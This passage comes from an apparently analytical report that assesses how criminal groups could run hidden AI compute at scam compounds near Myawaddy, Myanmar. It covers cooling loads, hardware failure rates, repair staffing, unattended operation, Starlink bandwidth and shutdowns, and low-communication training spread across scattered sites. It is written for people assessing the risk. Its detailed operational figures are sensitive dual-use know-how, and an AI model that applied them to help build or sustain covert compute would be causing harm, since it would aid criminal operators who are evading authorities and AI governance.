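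These racks are poorly suited to a small hidden site. They need pumps, heat exchangers, clean coolant and joints that don't leak, and one rack would draw more than the 71 kilowatts that the 100-kilowatt site has for computers. The operator can use air-cooled servers instead. A100 and H100 servers are commonly air-cooled, and manufacturers also sell air-cooled servers with eight B200s or B300s. One such B300 server has enough memory to hold any of the strongest open-weight models.

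### The cooling load of the reference sites

The heat to remove equals the electricity the computers draw. The table is based on air conditioners that move three units of heat for each unit of electricity, a reasonable assumption in a hot climate, and room units that remove 3.5 kilowatts each. The last column shows how much outside air the site would need if it used only fans.

| Firm power of the site | Heat from the computers | Equivalent in room air conditioners | Electricity for air conditioning | Outside air with fans alone |
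|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilowatts | 71 kilowatts | 20 | 24 kilowatts | 4 cubic metres a second |
| 1 megawatt | 714 kilowatts | 200 | 240 kilowatts | 40 cubic metres a second |
| 20 megawatts | 14.3 megawatts | 4,100 | 4.8 megawatts | 800 cubic metres a second |

This fits within the overhead already allowed for cooling and losses, but less efficient equipment would use more. According to Teague and colleagues, cooling and ventilation have historically used 25–40% of a data center's electricity. At 40%, the smallest site would have at most 60 kilowatts left for computers.

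A large scam compound already has a lot of cooling equipment. Under the earlier assumptions, air conditioning for 20,000 workers uses 2 to 4 megawatts of electricity, so it removes 6 to 12 megawatts of heat. That is many times what the 1-megawatt site needs, although the equipment is spread across hundreds of rooms. The largest site would need an industrial cooling plant, which would make the site easier to spot.

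Cryptocurrency mines often use only fans for cooling, but AI servers are less tolerant of heat and dust. Most air-cooled servers can run with incoming air at up to about 35°C, and hot-season afternoons around Myawaddy are often hotter than that. Evaporative coolers, which chill air by wetting it, work poorly in the humid rainy season. Unfiltered air also brings in dust, which clogs the cooling fins and dirties the optical connectors. One advantage of liquid cooling in this climate is that it can often use water at 30–40°C, which outdoor radiators can supply for most of the year without refrigeration.

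Chips that get too hot slow down before they stop working. Higher midday temperatures cut training speed by 1–2% even in a professionally cooled Meta building, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Hot server rooms can also cause memory errors and faults in the links between chips, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Repeated heating and cooling can loosen a chip's connection to its board, so these connections would wear out faster at a site that loses power every day.

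Backup power has to cover the cooling as well as the computers. With the air conditioning off, 71 kilowatts of servers running on batteries in a 300-cubic-metre room would warm the air by about 12 degrees a minute if the air absorbed all the heat. The walls and equipment would absorb some of it, but the servers would probably still have to shut down within minutes.

### How one failed part stops a training run

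Large models usually train synchronously. Each chip works on its share of a step, and then all the chips exchange results before any starts the next. If one chip stops, the others wait, and usually the whole job has to restart.

The best historical record of hardware failures comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, the run had 466 interruptions. Meta had planned 47, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems and 58.7% to GPU problems, but the counts in its table put the GPU share at 64%.

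Dividing the total running time by the number of interruptions gives a rate that an assessor can apply to other clusters:

16,384 chips × 1,296 hours / 419 ≈ 50,000 chip-hours per interruption.

If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 1,000 chips would therefore stop about every two days, and a server with eight chips about every nine months.

At the same rate, the 67 H100-equivalents at the smallest reference site would run for about a month between interruptions, the 670 at the 1-megawatt site for three days, and the 13,000 at the largest site for less than four hours. Matching the training compute of Kimi K2.5 would take eight months at the 1-megawatt site, with about 80 interruptions. A run of GPT-4's size would take 45 days at the 20-megawatt site, with about 280 interruptions.

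### What other clusters report

Several newer records are within a factor of two of this rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200s in a cluster used by South Korean companies. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week during the K2 model's training on 480 GPUs.

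Meta's research clusters did much worse. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs.

| Cluster | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000, at eight chips per server |
| Lablup | 504 | 3.2 days | 39,000 |
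| K2 | 480 | about a week | 81,000 |
| Meta, research jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,000 |

The failure rates differ partly because the teams count different things. Lablup's 17 failures are hardware and performance problems, but its training jobs ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours of running, or once every 27,000 chip-hours.

Another part comes from how well a team removes faulty machines. The developers of a small AI model for phones cut their cluster's daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, partly by excluding faulty machines before training (*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, 2025). *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) found that a single GPU caused 99% of one serious type of memory error on an American supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. An operator with smuggled chips couldn't return a faulty chip like that one.

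A reasonable estimate for an enclave is one interruption every 10,000 to 80,000 chip-hours, with the lower figure for second-hand chips in a hot room. At these rates, the 1-megawatt site would stop once every 15 hours to five days.

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball found that the copper connections between chips in the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack, were still unreliable after extensive testing, and that the tools for diagnosing them were poor. Nobody had yet completed a large training run on these racks. The design was new then and has presumably improved, but some of the world's most experienced operators could not make it reliable at first.

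Inference suffers much less from failures. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 weeks on an Nvidia cluster of 918 GPUs that ran about 150 copies of various models. The copies restarted 5,762 times, or about once every three days each. But the median restart took only 3.5 minutes, and restarts used about 0.1% of the cluster's GPU-hours. Broken chips were rarely the cause. The paper confirms only three faults that required a GPU reset, although 1,319 of the restarts could not be classified.

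### Checkpoints, spare machines and automatic restart

A training run survives interruptions by saving checkpoints, which are copies of its complete state. After a failure, the operator removes the faulty machine, adds a spare and resumes from the last checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses more work at each failure. A standard formula gives the best interval:

interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures).

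Lablup's cluster paused for about 18 seconds to save and ran for 56 hours between failures, so the best interval between saves works out to 45 minutes. It actually saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes for most of the run. Each failure lost 59 minutes of work on average, and reloading took another 33 minutes.

A hidden site would probably have slower storage. Suppose the 1-megawatt site needs five minutes to save and has a failure every three days. It should save every three and a half hours, and it would lose about 5% of its time to saving, repeated work and reloading. If it also waited eight hours for someone to deal with each failure, the loss would rise to 14%.

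Delays matter far more at the largest site. With a 30-second save and Lablup's reload time, it would lose nearly a fifth of its time. An extra hour of waiting after each failure would raise the loss to a third, so the site couldn't rely on people to restart its jobs.

Good automation can remove most of this work, but it is hard to build. Meta kept Llama 3 training for more than 90% of the elapsed time and needed significant manual intervention only three times. On Lablup's cluster, automatic retries got the job running again in only 4 of 12 episodes, though manual recovery succeeded even less often. Salpekar and colleagues tested a method that restarts only the group of machines containing the fault while the others continue training. On about 100,000 GPUs, it raised the share of useful training time from 44% to 80%.

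Many failures need no new parts. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which restarting on the same hardware was enough for 22.7% of failures at the Chinese company ByteDance and 73% on a cluster of 256 GPUs. The other failures require a reset, a repair or a replacement, so the operator needs spare machines. Lablup's cluster had 3 spare servers for 60 in use, and the K2 team kept 4 for 60. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs would need 5–20% extra capacity. For the 1-megawatt site's 84 servers, that means 4 to 17 more, a range that includes the 10% reserve priced earlier.

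### Hands-on repair and the people it takes

Some of the most common repairs are simple. Optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for the fibres between servers, often work again after a technician unplugs them and plugs them back in. Teague and colleagues also mention cleaning dust off the fibres. Other repairs include replacing fans, power supplies and drives, or swapping a whole server for a spare.

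Larger sites need more network repairs. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the Llama 3 interruptions. At that rate, network failures would interrupt training about every five weeks at the 1-megawatt site and every two days at the largest site. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports a much lower rate at Alibaba, where 0.057% of server links fail each month. Dust and poor installation would push a hidden site towards the Llama 3 rate. A site with one server needs almost none of this repair work, because its chips communicate inside the server.

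Finding the fault is harder than replacing the part. A chip can return wrong results without reporting an error, and the only sign may be that the model stops learning properly. In one such case, ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, and some of their investigations took several days. Operators also need to monitor for faults. On the supercomputer that Cui and colleagues studied, one memory fault continued for 17 days because nobody noticed it.

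Mining technicians already replace faulty machines and could do much of the physical work. With some training, they could also reseat transceivers and swap servers. They would need help replacing an accelerator on a server's main board, maintaining coolant loops and working out which of 84 servers is corrupting a training run. A capable model running at the site could read the error logs and guide them, so lack of expertise is a weaker barrier than it was a few years ago.

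Even experienced companies send broken accelerators back to the supplier. *SIGMA* (2025), a report on a cluster of about 2,000 newly developed accelerators, identifies the outside servicing schedule as the main cause of slow repairs. Technicians in an enclave would have to rely on their stock of spares instead.

The table gives rough staffing estimates for training, using the Llama 3 rate for hardware faults only. Repairs at the smallest site can wait until morning, but the estimates assume that every other site has someone available around the clock, which takes at least four people per post.

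| Firm power | Servers with eight chips | Time between hardware faults | Staff for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilowatts | 8 | about 6 weeks | One or two people, on call |
| 1 megawatt | 84 | 4 days | 4–6 technicians, 1–2 cluster engineers |
| 20 megawatts | 1,600 | 5 hours | 15–25 technicians, 5–10 engineers |

The operator of the largest site would have trouble finding that many engineers willing to live under a militia's protection, but the smallest site would need only occasional visits from one competent person.

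### Microsoft's sealed underwater data center

An operator might try to do without repairs. Microsoft's Project Natick is the best-known test of this. In 2018 the company lowered a sealed steel container with 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland and left it there for two years without maintenance. Microsoft reported a failure rate one-eighth that of servers on land.

DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives slightly different figures. Six of the 855 submerged servers (0.7%) failed in 25 months, while 8 of the 135 comparison servers on land (5.9%) failed. The submerged servers were almost certainly more reliable, but with so few failures, the true failure rate on land could be anywhere from about 3 to 24 times the rate underwater.

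Microsoft's researchers credited the dry nitrogen in the container, which is less corrosive than ordinary air, and the absence of people who might bump the equipment. DCD also mentions the sea's steady temperature. A hot, dusty room in an enclave would have none of these advantages, so the comparison servers on land are a better guide to hardware failures there than the submerged ones.

Natick is encouraging for unattended inference because Microsoft left failed servers switched off and the others took over their work. Separate AI servers, each running its own copy of a model, could do the same. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a system that keeps a damaged server in use by running the model on the remaining GPUs after one of eight fails. This works only if the model fits in their memory. Seven B300s have about 2,000 gigabytes, enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1,561 gigabytes.

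The test is much weaker evidence about training. Natick had no GPUs and no dense optical network joining its servers into one machine. The container drew 240 kilowatts, or about 280 watts per server, and a server with eight B200s draws about 50 times as much as one of those servers. Teague and colleagues conclude that a large training run underwater would need either very difficult maintenance or massive redundancy.

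Microsoft ended the project in 2024. A senior executive told DCD that it had worked, but many observers suspected that Microsoft dropped it because sealed equipment was hard to service and upgrade.

### How much of an unrepaired site would survive

Suppose that nobody replaces any parts, though an operator can still restart servers remotely. If a share f of the working servers fails permanently each month, the share still working after t months is

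(1 − f)^t.

The best available figure for f comes from IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month. Many but not all of those failures needed repair by the vendor, so the permanent loss could be lower. In the Llama 3 record, an eight-chip server had a hardware interruption about every 11 months, or 9% a month. The two studies in *Leto* found that 27–77% of failures need more than a restart, which gives a similar range of 2–7% a month, including faults that a reset would fix.

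| Permanent loss per month | Basis | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | Natick's comparison servers on land, without GPUs | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| 1% | Half of IBM's lower rate | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 2% | IBM's lower rate | 78% | 62% | 48% |
| 5% | IBM's upper rate | 54% | 29% | 16% |

For a reasonably cooled site, 2% is a fair central estimate of the monthly server failure rate, so about half the servers would still work after three years. A 1-megawatt site that began with 19,000 agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on B300s would then have about 9,000. A site with one server has a 78% chance of still running after a year. With two servers, the chance that at least one still works is 95%.

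One technician who can move parts between servers would greatly change these figures. A server with one dead chip still has seven good ones. If every permanent fault were a single dead chip, a 2% monthly loss of servers would be a 0.25% monthly loss of chips, and combining the good chips into full servers would keep about 91% of the original chips in use after three years. Faults in main boards and power supplies would lower that figure.

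How long training can run unattended depends mostly on the quality of the automation. At Lablup's success rate, a run at the 1-megawatt site would probably stop for good within a week. If it needed significant manual intervention only as often as Meta's did, it could continue for more than a year. But few operators could match Meta's software, and Meta also had technicians who kept it supplied with working machines.

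Cooling and power equipment would probably fail before most of the servers did. Diesel generators need fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours, and air conditioners in dusty places need regular cleaning. A diesel-powered site therefore can't run unattended for even a few months. A single server on grid or solar power, with a spare air conditioner, could plausibly run for a year without a visit.

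## Compare the network links with the workload

A server that runs for a year without a visit is of little use unless its operator can send data in and get results out. This needs much less bandwidth than a commercial data center's connection provides, because the heaviest traffic in AI work is between chips in the same building.

### How much data each activity moves

Network speeds are usually given in megabits per second (Mbps) and file sizes in gigabytes. A byte is eight bits, so a transfer takes

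hours = gigabytes × 8,000 / (Mbps × 3,600).

An operator has to download a model only once. At 100 Mbps, one terabyte takes about 22 hours, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1,561 gigabytes, would take 35 hours, and the 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 would take about 10 hours. Somebody could bring the files on a drive instead, so even a site with no connection can have a model.

Text needs very little bandwidth. A thousand agents that each write 50 tokens a second produce 50,000 tokens a second. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, measured about 5 bytes per token in the text that users send to a model. At that rate, the thousand agents need about 2 Mbps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts 17 bits per token, which would lower the figure to about 0.85 Mbps.

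Many AI services send each small piece of a reply as soon as it is ready, wrapped in labels and other metadata that use more bandwidth than the text itself. Bouazizi found that replies sent this way take 398–440 bytes per token, so the same thousand agents would need 160–180 Mbps. An operator that controls both ends of the connection can avoid nearly all of this traffic.

The text that agents read also adds traffic. Quilici and colleagues recorded a median request of 88,000 tokens, or about 440 kilobytes of text. If the program that directs the agent runs elsewhere, it usually sends the whole text again at every step, so a thousand agents could need up to 430 Mbps into the site. Bouazizi points out that storing earlier text on the server reduces calculation but doesn't reduce traffic if the client keeps sending that text. If the program runs next to the model, the text stays inside the building.

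Browsing and video use more bandwidth. If a web page takes 2.5 megabytes and each agent loads one a minute, a thousand agents need about 330 Mbps. *Where Does My Call Go?* (Malekinasab, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured 1.4–2.2 Mbps for each incoming video stream in Google Meet and Microsoft Teams at a modest 720p. A thousand simultaneous video calls would therefore need 1,400–2,200 Mbps in each direction.

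The chips in a training cluster exchange far more data with each other than they read as training text. After each step, they exchange gradients, which are corrections to the model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a group of 128 H100s training a model with 405 billion weights exchanges 131 gigabytes a second, or about a million Mbps. The same group reads new training text at only 45 kilobytes a second, about one three-millionth of that rate. If the cluster is at a single site, the gradients travel through short cables between servers and don't use the outside link.

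The operator can deliver the training text before training starts. Qwen3-235B was trained on an estimated 36 trillion tokens, which take up 77 terabytes at 17 bits each. Sending that much data would take 71 days at 100 Mbps, but it could also be carried in on four large hard drives. After training, sending out a terabyte of weights takes four and a half days at 20 Mbps. Training one model across several distant sites is harder because the sites have to exchange gradients over the outside links.

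### How fast satellite links are

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the obvious link for a place without cables. Baburajan's *Starlink Subscribers Reach 13.6 Million as US Upload Speeds Jump 42%* (2026) cites Ookla test data showing that the median American user got 119.71 Mbps down and 20.73 Mbps up in the first half of 2026. Upload is the tighter limit for an AI site that serves outside users, because the site must upload the model's replies.

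Speeds closer to Myanmar are mostly lower. TelecomLead's *Starlink Speed in Asia Pacific* gives median download speeds in late 2025 of 99 Mbps in Malaysia, 89 in Bangladesh, 53 in the Philippines and 41 in Indonesia. At those speeds, downloading a terabyte takes 22 to 55 hours. In sub-Saharan Africa, the median download speed exceeded 50 Mbps in 16 of 23 countries in early 2026, according to Developing Telecoms' *Starlink beats sub-Saharan African ISPs on download speeds, but not latency*. Somalia was among the countries with the fastest uploads, at 21–28 Mbps.

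A customer's plan can affect speed more than location does. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Side Fingerprints of Service Tiering and Quota Throttling in Starlink*, tested one terminal in Cambridge, England, for nearly ten days. Its median download speed was 154 Mbps in normal service and 0.9 Mbps after the data quota was used up. Downloading a terabyte at the lower speed would take more than three months. But if uploads slow to the same rate, the link could still carry the plain text of about 450 agents.

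The table uses the American medians to show how many Starlink dishes each kind of traffic would need.

| Traffic | Mbps | Main direction | Dishes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents writing plain text | 2 | Out | 1 |
| The same text, streamed piece by piece with metadata | 160–180 | Out | 8–9 |
| 1,000 agents that receive their full text at every step | up to 430 | In | 4 |
| 1,000 agents that each load a web page a minute | 330 | In | 3 |
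| 1,000 video calls | 1,400–2,200 | Both | 70–110 |
| Gradients for 128 H100s | about 1 million | Inside the building | None |

The higher counts are optimistic, because dishes in the same place share the capacity of the satellites overhead.

At its limit of about 30,000 tokens a second, a server with eight B300s sends out 1.2 Mbps of plain text. If filled with these servers, the three reference sites would send out about 6, 60 and 1,200 Mbps. The smallest could use one dish and the 1-megawatt site could use three, but the largest would need fibre. These figures assume that every token goes to someone outside the site. Agents would send out less, because much of what they write is reasoning or commands for programs on the site.

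Bandwidth limits large-scale video work and the training of one model across distant sites. It hardly limits a single agent, thousands of text agents, the adaptation of a model or a training run in one building. Having only Starlink therefore rules out few AI activities at a site, though assessors often mistake bandwidth for the main barrier to all of them. Fast fibre is also weak evidence that a site runs AI, since scam workers need good connections too.

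### Delay and interruptions

Live conversation depends on delay as well as speed. On Starlink connections in seven Canadian towns, Malekinasab and colleagues found that a signal usually took less than 75–100 milliseconds to reach Google Meet's or Zoom's servers and return. The round trip took 120–160 milliseconds for Microsoft Teams, which often used more distant servers. Delays are longer where Starlink has no ground station nearby. The median delay is 127 milliseconds in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 222 in Liberia, compared with 39 in Kenya.

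These delays are tolerable for an AI voice call, though they add to the time the model needs to answer. Older satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, have much longer delays. Bouazizi's simulated geostationary link had a round trip of 680 milliseconds, which makes people talk over each other.

Interruptions are the bigger problem for video. Starlink links vary more than ground links because of satellite handovers every 15 seconds, changes in load and bad weather, according to research reviewed in *Risk-Aware Safe Throughput Forecasting for Starlink Networks* (2026). In the Canadian tests, a ten-minute Google Meet call froze 20–34 times, for a total of 9–13 seconds, while Microsoft Teams calls froze for 21–76 seconds. This gap shows that software can hide many of the link's faults. A scammer who uses AI to fake a face on a video call could probably blame a few freezes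 on a bad connection.

Text agents can still complete tasks despite such faults. Bouazizi ran 200 tasks with an AI assistant under ten simulated network conditions, including a congested 1 Mbps link with heavy packet loss, and all 200 succeeded. The average task took 11.4 seconds on the normal connection and 26.6 on the congested one. Uploading video for a model to analyse slowed far more on the congested link, from 5 seconds per request to about 50.

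### What links the Myawaddy compounds have had

The compounds first relied on cables and mobile signals from Thailand. Satellite dishes began to appear on their roofs in 2023, after Thailand briefly tried to cut the compounds off, according to an aid worker quoted in The Nation's *Myanmar Scammers Adopt Starlink in Bid to Evade Internet Blackout* (2025). International Justice Mission, an American group that fights trafficking, used advertising data from mobile phones to count 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds in April 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, before Thailand's internet blockade took full effect. The figure is probably the number of phones rather than dishes, and the group thinks it may be too low.

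AFP's *Myanmar scam centres booming despite crackdown, using Musk's Starlink* (2025) reports that Starlink was Myanmar's largest internet provider every day from 3 July to 1 October 2025, up from 56th in late April. The ranking came from APNIC, the internet registry for Asia and the Pacific, which estimates each provider's share from the number of online advertisements its users see.

That method failed in Myanmar. APNIC Labs' *A Second Look at Starlink and Geolocation* reports that two of the country's largest providers had apparently started blocking advertisements, one of them in April 2025. Their users largely disappeared from the count, which would have moved Starlink up the ranking even if it had gained no customers. APNIC Labs found no way to correct the figures. Starlink's rapid growth at the compounds is well documented, but there isn't good evidence that it became the country's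 largest provider.

The cutoffs began on 16 October 2025, when users in Myawaddy, Shwe Kokko and Wawlay suffered their first widespread outage, though some kept their connections, according to Mon News' *Starlink internet disrupted along Myawaddy border areas*. A few days later, Myanmar's army seized Starlink equipment in its raid on KK Park. On 22 October, a SpaceX executive announced that the company had disabled more than 2,500 kits near suspected scam centers, as Dawn (2025) reported. A single kit could have carried the plain text of a thousand AI agents.

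SpaceX restricted service further in 2026. Starlink has no license in Myanmar, so people there use terminals registered in other countries. On 2 July the company began cutting off terminals that had roamed too long or were outside their plan's area, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access*. It also blocked users from activating new, unregistered terminals. From 17 August, terminals could work abroad for only 30 days in a row unless the customer moved to a more expensive plan or registered in the new country, according to EU SEE's *SpaceX enforces stricter Starlink Roam policies, triggering widespread internet disruptions*.

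By then some compounds had moved to fibre. Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*, published on 17 August, describes cables running from Myawaddy through a conflict zone to compounds at the foot of Mount Mulayit. Operators there had paid 100,000–300,000 baht (about $3,000–10,000) for each Starlink dish, up to ten times the normal price. One resident said a paid-up Starlink connection could now "barely support two phones". Some locals suspect the cables cross Thai territory, but nobody has confirmed it.

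### Who can switch off a link, and how soon users replace it

Each kind of link has a different owner, and so a different off switch.

| Link | Who can switch it off | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cable or mobile signal from Thailand | Thai authorities and telephone companies | Compounds expanded their use of Starlink, which some already had |
| Starlink | SpaceX, one terminal at a time or across an area | Some compounds had switched to fibre within about six weeks of the July 2026 cutoffs |
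| Fibre from Myawaddy | The provider, Myanmar's government if it controls the provider, or any armed group along the route | No reported cut to the Mount Mulayit cables as of August 2026 |
| Myanmar's mobile networks | The operators, on the government's orders | Civilians in many areas turned to Starlink |

SpaceX has the most precise control over access, because it can disable a terminal without entering the territory. Thai police could only ask the company to do so. A cable is harder to cut from abroad, and the armed group best placed to cut it may be the one protecting the site. Mobile service can also return. 4G became available in the border town of Payathonzu in early August 2026, just as Starlink users there were expecting a shutdown, according to Burma News International's *ATOM, Mytel Mobile Services Restored in Payathonzu Following Starlink Shutdown Reports*.

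Rich users can replace a link much more easily than poor users can. A $10,000 dish costs less than 2% as much as a smuggled B300 server. Fulcrum's *The Humanitarian Costs of Starlink's Policy* reports that civilians often share one terminal among about 100 people, at roughly $120 a month. Local sources told Fulcrum that the scam syndicates had probably already moved to better connections.

SpaceX disconnected over a fifth of the Starlink devices in Myanmar between June and October 2026, according to the rights group Athan, cited in Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026). Many civilians had no alternative to Starlink, because the government has cut telephone and internet service in more than 40% of townships. In November, aircraft bombed a village in Sagaing and killed 11 people, four of them children. A resident said a warning had gone out online but could not reach the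 village without Starlink. A month earlier, residents of another village had received an online warning and left in time.

On 26 November, DVB's *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline* (2026) reported another cutoff, on the opposite side of the country from Myawaddy. In Burma News International's *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar*, civil society groups ask the company to target the scam gangs instead of whole regions and offer to help verify legitimate users. A targeted cut would spare more civilians, but someone would have to know where the site is.

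The effect of losing a network link depends on what the AI site is running. Agents that write to people or search the web stop within minutes and can resume when the operator finds another link. A single-site training run that already has its data can continue for months, and somebody can carry the finished weights out on a drive.

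## Test whether many small sites could train one model together

Several cryptocurrency mines in ungoverned territory have drawn about 1 megawatt or more, but no known mine or compound there has 20 megawatts, the power of the largest reference site. Twenty of the smaller sites would together have that much. Each could run agents without a link to the others. Training one model together is harder, because ordinary training exchanges far more data than an internet connection can carry.

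### Why ordinary training exchanges data at every step

In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of text and calculate gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. In data-parallel training, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process a different part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same correction, which keeps the copies identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update each other several times a second.

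Large clusters also divide the model among their chips, which requires even faster links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put typical speeds at hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens between servers. A 100 Mbps internet link carries about a hundredth of a gigabyte a second.

Companies can still spread ordinary training over several sites if they lay their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run at 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each link would carry 6 million gigabits a second, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. By comparison, a business connection carrying 10 gigabits a second would take a second to exchange the gradients of a model with only 560 million weights.

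*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes company training across several large clusters from community training over the internet. Hidden sites would have to use the community projects' methods, since their operators could hardly lay private fibre across borders and front lines.

### How low-communication training works

The best-known of these methods is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

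1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for hundreds of steps, 500 in the main experiment, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
4. An outer optimiser, the rule that merges the sites' work, averages the differences and updates the shared model.
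5. Every site downloads the updated model and begins the next round.

With k sites, the merge is roughly

average difference = sum of (old weights − new weights at each site) / k

new shared weights = old weights − outer learning rate × average difference.

The outer learning rate sets how far the shared model moves. The outer optimiser also uses momentum, so the model keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked better than plain averaging.

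The DiLoCo paper tested its method on a model with 150 million weights, using eight groups of chips. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower means the model predicts text better. That was slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary training with the same time and compute, and DiLoCo communicated 500 times less. Training one copy for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. When the groups exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%.

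That model was tiny, but the method has since worked on larger ones. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models with 10 billion weights, with the copies exchanging updates every 30 steps. Compared with ordinary training, the error was 0.19% lower with two copies and 0.29% higher with four.

### What a 100-megabit link allows

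A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Sending that over a 100 Mbps link takes about three hours one way. At 4 bits, the update shrinks to 35 gigabytes and takes about 47 minutes. Each site also has to receive the merged result, which doubles the time if it can't send and receive at the same time.

Suppose a step takes 10 seconds. Charles and colleagues assume a range from 0.8 seconds for a model with 10 billion weights to 26 seconds for one with 405 billion.

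| How the sites exchange updates | Training between exchanges | Time to send and receive | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 10 seconds | 6.2 hours | 0.04% |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 83 minutes | 6.2 hours | 18% |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 83 minutes | 93 minutes | 47% |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits, while training continues | 83 minutes | 93 minutes | 89% |

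Over 100,000 training steps, exchanging 16-bit updates at every step would take 71 years, while exchanging 4-bit updates every 500 steps would take 13 days. Most of those 13 days could overlap with training, because Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of the method, sends the model in pieces while the sites keep working.

Sites can also leave out most of the update. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the weights into blocks of up to 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each site stored the rest and added it to its next update, so most of the information arrived eventually. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which comes to about 0.22 bits per weight when averaged over all the weights. At that rate, an update for the 70-billion-weight model would be 1.9 gigabytes, and a site could send it in under three minutes.

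### The largest runs over the internet

Several groups have trained models this way. The table lists the main published runs. Where a developer gave no total, the compute figure is an estimate based on 6 FLOP per weight per training token.

| Run | Weights | Machines | Training compute (FLOP) | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 | Trained 82% of the time |
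| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | Not given | about 3 × 10^23 | Not given |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups, usually 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10^23 | Trained 94.5% of the time |
| Google DeepMind test, April 2026 | 12 billion | Data centers in four US regions | Not given | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods on the same links |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of an H100 cluster's efficiency |

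The company Prime Intellect developed INTELLECT-1. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), chips reached 43% of their maximum speed without outside communication, 41.4% with sites across the United States, and 36.2% with sites in America, Europe and Asia.

The next model in the series, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 machines for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Reinforcement learning suits scattered sites better, because most of them only generate attempts at tasks and send back text, and can work from a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. But the larger INTELLECT-3 was trained on a centralised cluster.

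Covenant-72B is the largest completed run in the table. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. Compute alone doesn't reliably predict the quality of these models. Consilience, for example, scored 24.2%, about the same as random guessing.

The bandwidth that Lidin and colleagues report looks too low for the 70 seconds they say exchanges took. They give connection speeds of 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up. At 0.22 bits per weight, each site would need 143 seconds just to upload its update, and about ten minutes to download updates from 19 others. The figures would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, or if they applied to each of a site's eight chips. If the stated speeds are correct, the sites would have spent only about 62% of the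 time training. An assessor should therefore not take this run as proof that a 500 Mbps connection is enough for a model of this size.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the Google test used faster links, of 2–5 gigabits a second. Google also simulated eight data centers, which needed 0.84 gigabits a second with the new method and 198 with ordinary training.

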